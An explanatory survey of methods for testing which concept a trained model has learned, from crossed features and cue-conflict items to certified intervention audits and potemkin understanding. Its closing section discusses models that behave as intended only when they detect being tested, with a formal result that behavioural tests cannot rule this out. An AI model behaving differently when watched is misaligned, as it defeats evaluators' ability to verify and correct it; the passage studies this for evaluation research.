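If two features always occurred together in training, the evaluator can cross them, so that the test contains every combination. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, use handwritten digits in coloured ink. In the simpler version of their task, every large digit (5 to 9) is red and every small one is green. At least four rules for "this digit is large" fit those images:

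| Rule | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is large | no | no | yes | yes |
| The ink is red | no | yes | no | yes |
| Both | no | no | no | yes |
| Either | no | yes | yes | yes |

The rules differ only in the two middle columns, which never occur in training. A test with only small red digits would show whether ink matters on its own, but a model that labelled them "no" might follow either the size rule or the "both" rule. Large green digits distinguish these two rules. The crossed design therefore also tests for rules that combine the two features, which an evaluator who thought only of "size or ink" might have missed.

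Crossing features during training can also show how a learner uses them. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, describe a task in which green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. After training, the learner has to name a green circle. The answer depends on what it saw in training and on whether it applies a simple rule or compares the new object with remembered ones:

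| Training examples | Learner that uses a rule | Learner that uses overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either answer | either answer |
| green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either answer |

The first training set shows whether the learner prefers colour or shape. The second, a baseline, shows whether it can use colour when the shape is new. A rule learner infers from the purple diamond in the third set that shape doesn't determine the name. A similarity learner still compares the green circle with both the dax, which has the same colour, and the one fep that has the same shape. The drop in accuracy from the second set to the third therefore measures reliance on similarity. In simulations, a linear classifier showed no drop, a Gaussian process (a method that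 predicts from similar examples) showed a large one, and a small neural network fell in between.

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "river shoe lizard cloud pear" and the same string with "lizards" in place of "lizard". If the model's label changes, the edit caused the change. A contrast set applies the same idea to a small group of edits around an existing test item. Evaluators usually give credit only for getting the whole pair or set right, since a model that always outputs yes gets half of this pair right. A pair separates only the candidates that disagree about whether the edit matters. This one separates the word rule from the letter rule, but not from the capitals rule, which gives the same two labels as the word rule.

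In a cue-conflict item, one feature points to one category and a second feature to another. The best-known example is a 2019 test in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Standard image networks classified these images by texture more often than by shape, and people did the opposite.

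Conflict items are especially informative when there are more than two categories, because a wrong answer can then be either the rival concept's label or an unrelated one. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to name four shapes that usually came with matching textures. The network was right on 100% of images with matching textures and 3.8% of images with conflicting textures. It gave the texture's label to 93.7% of the conflict images, so it wasn't just guessing.

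### Testing with and without a misleading sound

Evaluators can also remove a misleading cue and see whether accuracy falls. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes did this with classifiers for five kinds of sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (2026). For each kind, they trained one model on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They then tested the model on two sets that had the same recordings of the other four kinds, but only one set had the second sound in its target recordings.

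The score was recall, averaged over the target recordings and all the others. For each target, the researchers also trained a model on recordings without the misleading sound. The last two columns give each model's recall on the test set with the misleading sound minus its recall on the set without it:

| Target | Misleading sound | Trained with the misleading sound | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
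| Liquid | female speech | +0.268 | 0.000 |
| Bird | wind | +0.176 | +0.083 |
| Car | male speech | +0.130 | +0.006 |
| Applause | laughter | +0.075 | −0.098 |
| Dog | clock | −0.006 | −0.035 |

The first four differences for the models trained with the misleading sound are statistically significant. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these models learned the shortcut and the dog model did not, which makes dogs and clocks a useful negative control. The dog result also shows that a misleading cue can be present throughout training without the model learning to depend on it.

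The recordings with laughter are not edited copies of those without it, so one set may be harder. The models trained without the misleading sounds provide a check. The bird model trained without wind also did better on the windy recordings, by 0.083, so about half of the 0.176 difference may not come from a learned shortcut. For applause, the model trained without laughter found the recordings with laughter harder, so the shortcut's effect may be nearer 0.17 than 0.075. These adjusted figures are rough because each test set had about 50 target recordings and each recall has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.08.

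### Choosing items by expected information

With many candidate concepts and many possible test items, the evaluator needs a way to choose the next item. Statisticians studied this problem in the 1960s for rival scientific models. In 1965, William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed choosing the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most. George Box and William Hill objected in 1967 that this ignores measurement noise and uncertainty about each model's parameters. *GPdoemd* (2018), a paper on software for such experiments, describes their objection.

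Box and Hill measured uncertainty about the models by entropy. If candidate i has probability p_i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy of the candidates' probabilities is zero if one candidate is certain and highest if all are equally likely. Box and Hill looked for the experiment expected to reduce entropy the most. In practice they maximised an upper bound on that reduction, according to *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018). Experiments continue until one model's probability is close to 1.

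If the five 'lizard' rules are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the model never slips, its answer to "river shoe zyrpluk cloud pear" reduces this entropy by 0.72 bits on average, because only one rule labels the string yes. Its answer to "river lizards LIZARD cloud pear" reduces it by 0.97 bits on average, because two rules label the string yes and three label it no. If the model slips on 10% of items, these reductions fall to 0.36 and 0.51 bits, so the second string is still the better choice.

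The best item also depends on what the evaluator already believes. If the evaluator gives the word rule a probability of 80% and the others 5% each, both of these strings become less useful than "river lizards LIZARD zyrpluk pear". That string gives 0.61 bits if there are no slips, because an answer of "no" would rule out three rivals.

This method has two known weaknesses. The first is that it ranks the candidates only against each other, so the least inaccurate one can win even if it describes the data poorly. Guido Buzzi-Ferraris and Pio Forzatti raised this objection in 1983. The remedy is to test each candidate on its own and be willing to reject them all. For example, suppose the best rule predicts only 6 of 10 answers. A model that followed the rule with a 10% slip rate would match 6 or fewer answers only about 1.3% of the time, which makes this explanation unlikely.

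The method's second weakness is that it tends to repeat a few kinds of item. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) warns that such repetition makes it hard to check anything beyond the comparison the experimenter had in mind. For instance, a test made entirely of 'lizard' and 'lizards' strings would not reveal that a model also accepts 'gecko'.

### Controversial stimuli

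The labels that each candidate concept gives are easy to work out when the candidates are rules about words, but not when they are neural networks. Researchers can instead search for inputs on which the networks disagree. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) synthesised such images to find out which networks best predict how people recognise handwritten digits. The networks were the candidates, and people took the place of the model under test.

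To make network A see a 7 and network B see a 3, the researchers started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to increase the score

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if both networks are confident and each rejects the other's digit. The researchers would have preferred to maximise expected information, but found it too difficult to calculate for such networks without strong assumptions.

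Thirty people rated how strongly each digit appeared to be present in 720 images on which two of nine candidate networks disagreed, and in 100 ordinary images. A network that models how images of each digit are distributed predicted the ratings best overall, although networks trained only to assign labels did better on the ordinary images. None of the nine networks predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong about how people see it, but both can be wrong. Many of the images looked like no digit at all to people.

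*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to judgments of how different two faces look. It compared six networks that had the same architecture but different training. Ninety people judged face pairs, 30 for each of three sets. With random pairs, and with pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than all the others. With pairs optimised to separate the networks' predictions, one network did, and it had learned to recover the settings of the graphics program that generated a face.

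A second optimised set gave the same result, but the winning network had an advantage, because the same program generated the test faces. The researchers also caution that a score on such a set isn't an absolute measure of quality. The items exaggerate the differences between candidates by design, so a low score doesn't imply poor performance on ordinary faces.

### Certifying agreement on edited inputs

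Khanzadeh and colleagues provide a rule, with a guarantee, for when an evaluator can stop testing. It applies to tests that change an input and observe how the model responds. Each change, or intervention, has a cost that depends on how far it departs from the original input. The separation cost of two candidates is the lowest cost of any permitted intervention on which they give different answers, or infinite if there is no such intervention.

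Changing one word in the string "lizard shoe stone cloud pear" can separate the word rule from the letter rule, since replacing 'lizard' with 'lizards' is enough. Separating the word rule from "contains 'lizard' but not both 'river' and 'lamp'" takes two changes, one to add 'river' and one to add 'lamp'. An evaluator who tried every single-word change to this string would therefore find no case where those last two rules disagree.

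One of the paper's theorems gives a limit on what anyone can learn without interventions. Suppose two candidates fit all the ordinary data but give different answers on a share d of the permitted interventions. Someone who sees only the ordinary data has the same evidence whichever candidate is true, so they must reach the same conclusion either way. Wherever the candidates disagree, that conclusion is wrong for at least one of them. The error rate if the first candidate is true and the error rate if the second is true therefore add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. More ordinary data does not lower this limit if it never includes inputs that separate the candidates.

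The main experiment uses image networks. Each image contains three handwritten digits, and the first is a pointer. A small pointer selects the second digit and a large one selects the third. The correct label is yes if the selected digit is large. Ink hue runs from green (0) to red (1), and in ordinary images large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore label every ordinary image correctly from hue instead of shape.

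Standard networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, changing its hue or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' predictions differed from the labels based on shape on 26% of these edits. Labels based on hue differ from the shape labels on 26.6% of the same edits, so the networks behaved much like a rule based on hue.

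The error on edits was much lower when the training data contained more separating examples. With 60,000 training images, the error was 13.3% if one digit in a hundred had a random hue and 3.2% if one in ten did. With only 100 training images, it was 28.3% even though one digit in ten had a random hue.

**The query loop.** For the audits themselves, the researchers built 18 networks that process each digit separately and pass on a single number for it. The auditor sees those numbers and the outputs for 3,000 ordinary images, and knows how the network combines the numbers. What remains unknown is how each number depends on the digit's size and hue. The auditor then takes one image and repeats these steps:

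1. Keep every candidate that fits the ordinary images and all the answers so far.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates differ by more than 0.05 in the output probability.
3. Make that change to the image, run the network, and discard the candidates that predicted a different answer.
4. Stop when no intervention within a chosen cost limit, called the radius, separates any of the remaining candidates.

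There are infinitely many candidates here, so the auditor cannot compare them one by one. Instead, for each intervention, an optimisation program calculates the highest and lowest outputs that any remaining candidate allows. If these two outputs are close enough for every intervention within the radius, the auditor can stop.

**What the certificate guarantees.** If the true description of the network is among the initial candidates, the loop never discards it. When the loop stops, all remaining candidates agree with one another, and therefore with the network, to within 0.05 on interventions inside the radius. The auditor can verify the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true. Several candidates may remain, and may still differ on interventions outside the radius.

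With a radius of 0.5, the auditor needed 13.6 interventions per image on average, out of about 212 permitted ones. The researchers compared the total cost of the interventions with two simpler ways of choosing them:

| How the auditor chose interventions | Total cost, radius 0.5 | Total cost, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that separates two candidates | 4.0 | 22.4 |
| Random, among those that separate two candidates | 5.3 | 28.5 |
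| Random, among all permitted | 33.9 | 333.1 |

Most of the saving comes from skipping interventions on which the candidates agree, rather than from choosing the cheapest of the rest. In the simpler version with only red and green ink, where 64 candidates fit the ordinary images, the auditor never needed more than six interventions to certify radius 2. No method can guarantee fewer, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 cases. Choosing the intervention with the most expected information per unit of cost had the same average cost as choosing the cheapest one on which the candidates disagreed.

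These figures are per image, so certifying a network's behaviour on 1,000 images would take about 13,600 interventions at this rate. A radius of 0.5 covers only changes of hue, since swapping a digit counts as a distance of 1.

The researchers checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention. For the 15 networks that the candidates could describe in principle, the initial set included the true description for 96% of images, and every certificate for those images was correct. For the other images, the auditor's estimates from ordinary data had wrongly excluded the true description, and 12% of the certificates were false.

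**When a network bypasses the assumed unit.** The remaining three networks were deliberately built to break the assumption. Each had the expected internal unit for the pointer digit, but chose between the other two digits by a separate route that ignored that unit. The certificates were correct as long as the auditor only edited images, because some candidate still predicted the network's outputs. The problem arose when the auditor could also set the pointer unit directly. Every candidate wrongly predicted that this would affect which digit the network selected, and because they all agreed, the loop did not test the prediction.

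At radius 1, 97% of these runs ended with a false certificate. Adding up to twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the start, including those on which the candidates agreed, exposed the error in 97% of runs. An evaluator who uses only discriminating items therefore chooses efficiently among the candidates but often fails to notice that they are all wrong. Including a few random items helps correct for this.

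### Controls for other causes of failure

A model that answers yes to "river shoe LIZARD cloud pear" may have learned the capitals rule. It may instead handle capital letters badly, or it may have understood "contains the word 'lizard'" as an instruction to ignore case. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator needs items that are just as unusual but on which the candidates agree. All five rules give the same labels to these strings:

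| Control string | Correct label | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| lizard river shoe cloud PEAR | yes | whether capitals elsewhere make the model miss the word |
| river shoe stone cloud PEAR | no | whether the model says yes to any string with capitals |
| lizard river shoe cloud pears | yes | whether a plural elsewhere makes the model miss the word |
| river shoe stones cloud pear | no | whether the model says yes to any string with a plural |

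The controls need to include both labels. Suppose the model says yes to five different strings with 'LIZARD'. A model that follows the capitals rule with a 10% slip rate would give all five answers 59% of the time, and one that guesses whenever it sees capitals would do so 3% of the time. A model that says yes to every string with capitals would always do so, so the five answers slightly favour this explanation over the capitals rule. A few strings whose correct answer is no, such as "river shoe stone cloud PEAR", would distinguish the two.

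To check whether the model misread the instruction, the evaluator can state that only lower-case 'lizard' counts and repeat the test. If the model now answers no to 'LIZARD' and still gets the controls right, it could apply the intended concept all along, and the original wording caused the error. This check works only for models that take instructions. For a classifier trained on labelled examples, a separate task can test whether it is able to apply the concept, as the MSGS control tasks did.

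Park and colleagues laid artificial textures over photographs and trained simple classifiers to sort them into ten categories, using features from existing image networks. When the texture always matched the label in training, the classifiers were right on only 11.4% of test images in which the texture and the object indicated different categories. With the texture removed, they were right on 35.6%, compared with 65.9% for classifiers trained with textures unrelated to the label. The texture had therefore overridden some of what the first classifiers had learned about the objects, but they had also learned less about the objects than the second group had.

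In another condition, the training images were degraded but the texture still matched the label. These classifiers scored 12.9% without the texture, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects that the texture could override. Their 5.6% score on the conflict images does not show this.

Poorly made conflict items can make both cues hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Geirhos and colleagues' images. When image networks could choose any of their usual labels, they named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. In a replacement set of images that show one clear cue at a time, they named the shape on 46% and the texture on 63%. The standard score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it doesn't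 show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores 80%, the same as a model that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%, so evaluators should report both rates.

Tests that remove a cue also need controls, as a recent disagreement over ImageNet-trained networks shows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that conflict items show which cue a network follows when two disagree, but not how much it relies on each in ordinary images. They altered one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

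But shuffling may damage images more than smoothing does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the alterations comparable. They measured how much each alteration reduced the ability of a fixed set of hand-designed image features to separate the categories, and compared alterations with similar reductions. All five networks of the same general type then lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when warping distorted shape, which suggests the opposite conclusion, that they rely more on texture.

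The matching is only approximate, because the networks may use information that the hand-designed features miss. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, so the matching may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the dispute shows that a fall in accuracy is weak evidence about which cue a model relies on unless the evaluator knows how much useful information each alteration removed.

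### When models train on the test items

Discriminating items are much less useful if the model under test was trained on them. A model that learned the rival concept would normally get such an item wrong, but it will get it right if it has memorised the answer.

With a 10% slip rate, each intended answer on a new item multiplies the odds for the intended concept by 9. Now suppose that a model with the rival concept has memorised a share m of the items and gives the intended label on 90% of those. The factor becomes

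0.9 / (0.9m + 0.1(1 − m))

Each intended answer multiplies the odds that the model learned the intended concept rather than the rival one by 1.8 if a rival model would have memorised half of the items, and by about 1.1 if it would have memorised 90%. Ten intended answers would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion on new items, by 357 with half of the items memorised, and by only 2.5 with 90% memorised. These totals assume that memorisation and slips are independent from item to item. A wrong answer is still informative, and is more surprising if the model has seen the item before.

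Training on discriminating items can also teach the intended concept. In the experiment with coloured digits, giving one digit in ten a random hue brought the networks' answers on edited images close to the shape-based labels. But success on the training items cannot show whether a model has learned the concept. In the task with green and purple objects, a learner that relies on similarity can see a purple diamond and a purple circle, both called fep, without working out that shape is irrelevant. It would label those two objects correctly if tested on them again, but could still mislabel the green circle.

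Golan and colleagues trained one of the networks in their digit study on many images that contained no digit, to teach it to reject them. The network still detected digits in newly synthesised images that people found meaningless.

A fair test of a model that may have seen the published items needs new ones. For simple rules, a program can generate many, but changing only the surrounding words may not be enough, because a model that has learned to reject 'lizards' as a special case will also reject it in a new string. 'Lizardfish', a real fish, is a better test because the letter rule accepts it and the word rule does not.

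## Concepts missing from the list of alternatives

Test items designed to separate the listed rules can expose an unlisted rule only by luck. An evaluator thinks of testing 'lizardfish', for example, only after thinking of the letter rule. A model could give the intended label to every string designed to separate the five 'lizard' rules and still output yes for strings containing 'gecko'.

### The argument from unconceived alternatives

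Scientists have the same problem when they choose between theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that refuting the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, because light might be something else entirely. Scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its competitors. Building on Duhem's worry, the philosopher Kyle Stanford holds that this method is reliable only if they have first considered all the plausible alternatives, and he argues from past cases that they often haven't.

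In one case, Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, explains that Darwin did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have serious competitors that nobody has thought of.

A parallel argument applies to tests of models:

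1. The evaluator concludes that a model learned the intended concept because tests have ruled out every rival on a list.
2. This reasoning is reliable only if the list includes all the plausible rivals.
3. Researchers have repeatedly found models following rules that nobody had listed.
4. So the current list probably omits a plausible rival too.
5. So ruling out the listed rivals is not enough to show that the model learned the intended concept.

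Plenty of evidence supports premise 3. The experts surveyed about emergent misalignment failed to predict it, and few people would have listed "the second smallest of the rarest colour codes" as an alternative to "the colour in the middle". In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a language model that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The model relied on the names of actors, and replacing a name often reversed its classification.

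The step from 3 to 4 is less secure. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford studied only theories that scientists later abandoned. If scientists are good at comparing the theories they know, then a theory they abandon will usually have lost to one that nobody had conceived when they adopted it. Stanford's cases would therefore look the same whether or not current theories have unconceived competitors. The record for models has a similar bias. Researchers write papers about surprising shortcuts but rarely about lists that turned out to be complete, so the published cases show that lists can be incomplete but not how often they are.

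Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith raise the different objection that a scientific community may eventually think of alternatives that individual scientists miss. Evaluators can also benefit from this if they publish their lists and others add to them. But a model may be in use long before anyone suggests the missing rule.

The conclusion requires only that an omission is reasonably likely, which is weaker than premise 4. An evaluator can include that possibility in the calculation. In the earlier four-string test, the letter rule reached 87% on the assumption that one of the five rules was right. If the evaluator instead reserves 20% for "some other rule" and divides the rest equally among the five, the result depends heavily on a guess about a rule that nobody has described. If the other rule is as likely to give yes as no for each string, the letter rule ends at 79% and the other rule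 at 9%. But if the other rule is "contains 'lizard' or its plural", it predicts the same four answers as the letter rule, and it ends at 52% and the letter rule at 42%.

Random sampling doesn't require a list of candidate concepts. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 random items, the limit of about 0.1% on its disagreement rate holds whatever rule it follows. Discriminating items can't provide this limit because the evaluator didn't draw them at random.

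This is a good reply to the argument if the claim is about the model's labels on the test distribution, but not if the claim is about a wider range of inputs or about what the model bases its labels on.

### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people also rely on a list of rivals, although the examiner may never write it down. The rivals are the ways students tend to misunderstand the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work because these misunderstandings are few and predictable. For example, a student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the error. A model may misunderstand the subject in ways that no student does, which the exam wasn't designed to catch.

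Their formal version starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

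In Goldman and Kearns's terms, S is a teaching set for the correct interpretation, f\*, within the class of human interpretations. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f\* on all of S but differs on some other string. Each such string is a "potemkin".

Suppose people misread "contains the word 'lizard'" only as the letter rule or the capitals rule. The string "river lizards LIZARD cloud pear" is then a keystone set by itself, because only a person with the right rule labels it "no". A model that follows the 'zyrpluk' rule also labels it "no", so it passes the exam but has potemkin understanding.

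Mancoridis and colleagues prove that keystones are valid tests of models if the set of interpretations open to models, F_l, is the same as F_h, the set open to humans. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test would still be valid if models misunderstood in many non-human ways, as long as none of those misunderstandings gave the right answers on all the keystones.

The first of two procedures tested whether models could use the concepts they could define, with the definition as the keystone. The researchers asked seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, produce an example that met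 certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these later tasks that the model got wrong.

The second procedure measures self-contradiction and needs no new answer key. A model that answers a benchmark question correctly writes five more questions about the same concept. It answers each one and also writes a slightly wrong answer. The same model then grades the answers in separate queries, and each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The researchers also ran a simpler check of incoherence, in which a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was.

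The researchers doubled some of the rates so that 1 would mean performance no better than chance:

| Task | Reported rate | Share of errors before doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% (not doubled) |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% (not doubled) |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |

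Mancoridis and colleagues call the self-grading rate a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. If it approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. This reasoning supports a lower bound of 31% on errors, not 62%. It also counts every careless mistake as a failure to understand.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticises the doubling for making the results harder to interpret. (The post halves all three rates in the first procedure, although only the classification rate had been doubled.) More seriously, it objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers had no human comparison group. When they required some correct classifications as well as the definition, the models did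 only modestly better on further questions. That suggests a larger keystone set would not have fixed the problem for these models, but it doesn't show how people would do.

Queloz and Beckmann dispute that a model's failure shows a lack of understanding. In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the model could both explain the scheme and identify the error. It may have had what it needed to write the rhyme but failed to use it, and the answers alone can't show whether this happened.

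The example also fits the formal definition badly. An interpretation f only labels strings as valid or invalid, and the model labelled this pair correctly when asked. Its mistake was in writing a new line, which f does not describe. Also, a model that labels the same string differently on different occasions has no single interpretation to compare with f\*. High potemkin rates are therefore good evidence that a correct definition did not predict correct use in these models, but weaker evidence that the models held a definite, non-human concept.

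Newer results suggest that definitions are still an uncertain guide. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) started from the expectation that language models would be very good at recognising correct definitions, but found that they sometimes rejected correct definitions and often missed that a definition was incomplete, although they did notice when a term appeared in the wrong context. An evaluator who relies mainly on a model's judgment of a definition could therefore make both kinds of mistake.

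### Looking for unlisted rivals

Evaluators have an advantage over scientists because they can generate alternative concepts by training more models, without having to imagine them first. Ordinary retraining does this to some extent, as the 100 copies of BERT showed, but copies that differ only in their seed may all learn the same rule. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train several models to fit the same data using different features.

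Their method uses each model's input gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. A penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients pushes the models to respond to different changes. That penalty alone tends to produce models that rely on a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore encourages the models to respond to the ways natural images vary, which the researchers estimate from unlabelled images.

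They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. Each test set then kept the link between the label and one picture and randomised the others:

| Picture that determines the label | Standard training | Best of eight varied models | Model trained on that kind of test image |
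|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | about 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | about 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Models trained the standard way used only the digit. After further training without the penalties, the eight varied models included at least one that used each of the other pictures. Without the second penalty, even 1,024 models were worse on average than eight models trained with it.

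Lee, Yao and Finn developed a related method at about the same time. It trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled inputs of a different kind. Teney and colleagues note that a version with only two models could not have found all four rules in the collages.

These methods can find a rival only if the chosen type of network can learn it and the unlabelled data contain the relevant variation. If none of the unlabelled strings contains 'gecko', nothing leads the models to disagree about it. Each rival is a trained network with no description, so someone has to work out what it responds to. The training data allow any rival found this way, but the model under test may not have learned it.

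**Random probes** test that model directly. The evaluator draws items at random from a wider range than the planned test covers, without considering which rivals they might separate. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that up to twenty random probes exposed most of the certificates that were false because the candidate class omitted the truth. Twenty independent probes have an 88% chance of revealing a disagreement if the model departs from the intended concept on 10% of the wider range, but an 18% chance if it does so on 1%.

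A failed probe also doesn't identify the rule, even when it correctly shows that something is wrong. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It predicted legal turns almost all the time, but did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned the street map. Researchers later found an accurate map inside it and traced the errors to how it kept track of the taxi's position.

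**Automated search** can find rarer errors by trying many inputs and following up the promising ones. For the 'lizard' task, a program could try every word in a large dictionary in the same slot and would soon find 'gecko'. It would miss an exception that applies only when two particular words appear together, because a dictionary of 100,000 words gives ten billion ordered pairs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, notes that automated attacks on language models try more unusual inputs than fixed benchmarks but still have limited coverage, and that tests centred on English may miss weaknesses in other languages.

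Search also needs a way to recognise errors. The self-grading procedure of Mancoridis and colleagues searches for errors without an outside answer key, but it misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. For example, a model that consistently gives a haiku's second line eight syllables will write such a poem and then grade it as correct. An outside grader could catch this mistake, unless it makes the same one.

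The evaluator can also **withhold whole types of item**. Developers never see these items while training models or choosing between them, so they can't tune a model to them, even by accident. ArticulateRules does this with some of its altered inputs. Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, a medical benchmark in which models learn to recognise tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and are then tested on images from two other groups of hospitals. They trained varied classifiers on top of a fixed image network and found that the best classifier for the first withheld group was typically not the best for the second. Accuracy on images from the original hospitals did not predict accuracy on either withheld group.

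Passing a test on one withheld type is therefore limited evidence that a model will pass on the next. A small labelled sample of the actual target is much more informative. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the second group, fewer than 1,000, and found that the models' accuracy on these images had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest.

An evaluator can't withhold a type of item that nobody has thought of or collected. Withholding natural groups, such as hospitals or authors, partly solves this problem. Hospitals may differ in ways that nobody has identified, and a model that depends on one of those differences can fail at a withheld hospital even if nobody listed that difference as a rival concept.

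### "Behave as intended when being tested"

None of these methods works well against a model that behaves as intended only when someone is testing it. The philosopher André Kukla described a similar rival to any scientific theory T, in which the world behaves according to T when observed and in some other way when not. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kyle Stanford treats this rival as a version of Descartes' evil deceiver and sets it aside because it casts equal doubt on every claim to knowledge, not just on scientific theories.

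This answer is less convincing for models. Planets have no known way to respond to being observed, but a model's inputs may differ between testing and use, and the model can respond to the difference. So the rival is an ordinary hypothesis about how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.

Santos-Grueiro gives it a formal treatment. An evaluation regime, E, is a testing procedure that lets the evaluator observe a finite set H_E of interaction histories, each a sequence of inputs and responses. A hypothesis θ specifies how a model behaves in every possible history. It gives each action a a probability π_θ(a | h, z), where h is the history so far and z is any other information available to the model. Three definitions follow:

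- A model is **evaluation-aware** if its behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries some information about the evaluation regime. This does not require any intention to deceive. A model that simply breaks down when a familiar prompt format is missing also qualifies.
- A **behavioural alignment test** is a finite procedure that reaches its result from observable behaviour alone.
- A hypothesis is **verifiable** under E if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything the evaluator could observe.

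The theorem has three assumptions. First, the evaluator observes behaviour only in H_E. Second, behaviour depends on z under some of the possible hypotheses. Third, two of the hypotheses give the same behaviour throughout H_E and different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test using regime E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses in each history. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so each possible set of test results has the same probability under both.

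The conclusion is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the third assumption. A test can't separate two rules that agree on everything it can include, just as sums below 57 can't separate plus from quus. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, so the result would also hold for a model that couldn't detect tests. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility result. The theorem doesn't establish how probable the rival is, so the practical questions are what the model can detect and what the evaluator can observe.

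**What the model can detect.** A second result of Santos-Grueiro's limits how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let R be the regime (test or use, with equal probability), and let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between R and everything the model can observe, measured with natural logarithms. Let V be the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any set of actions. Then

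V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

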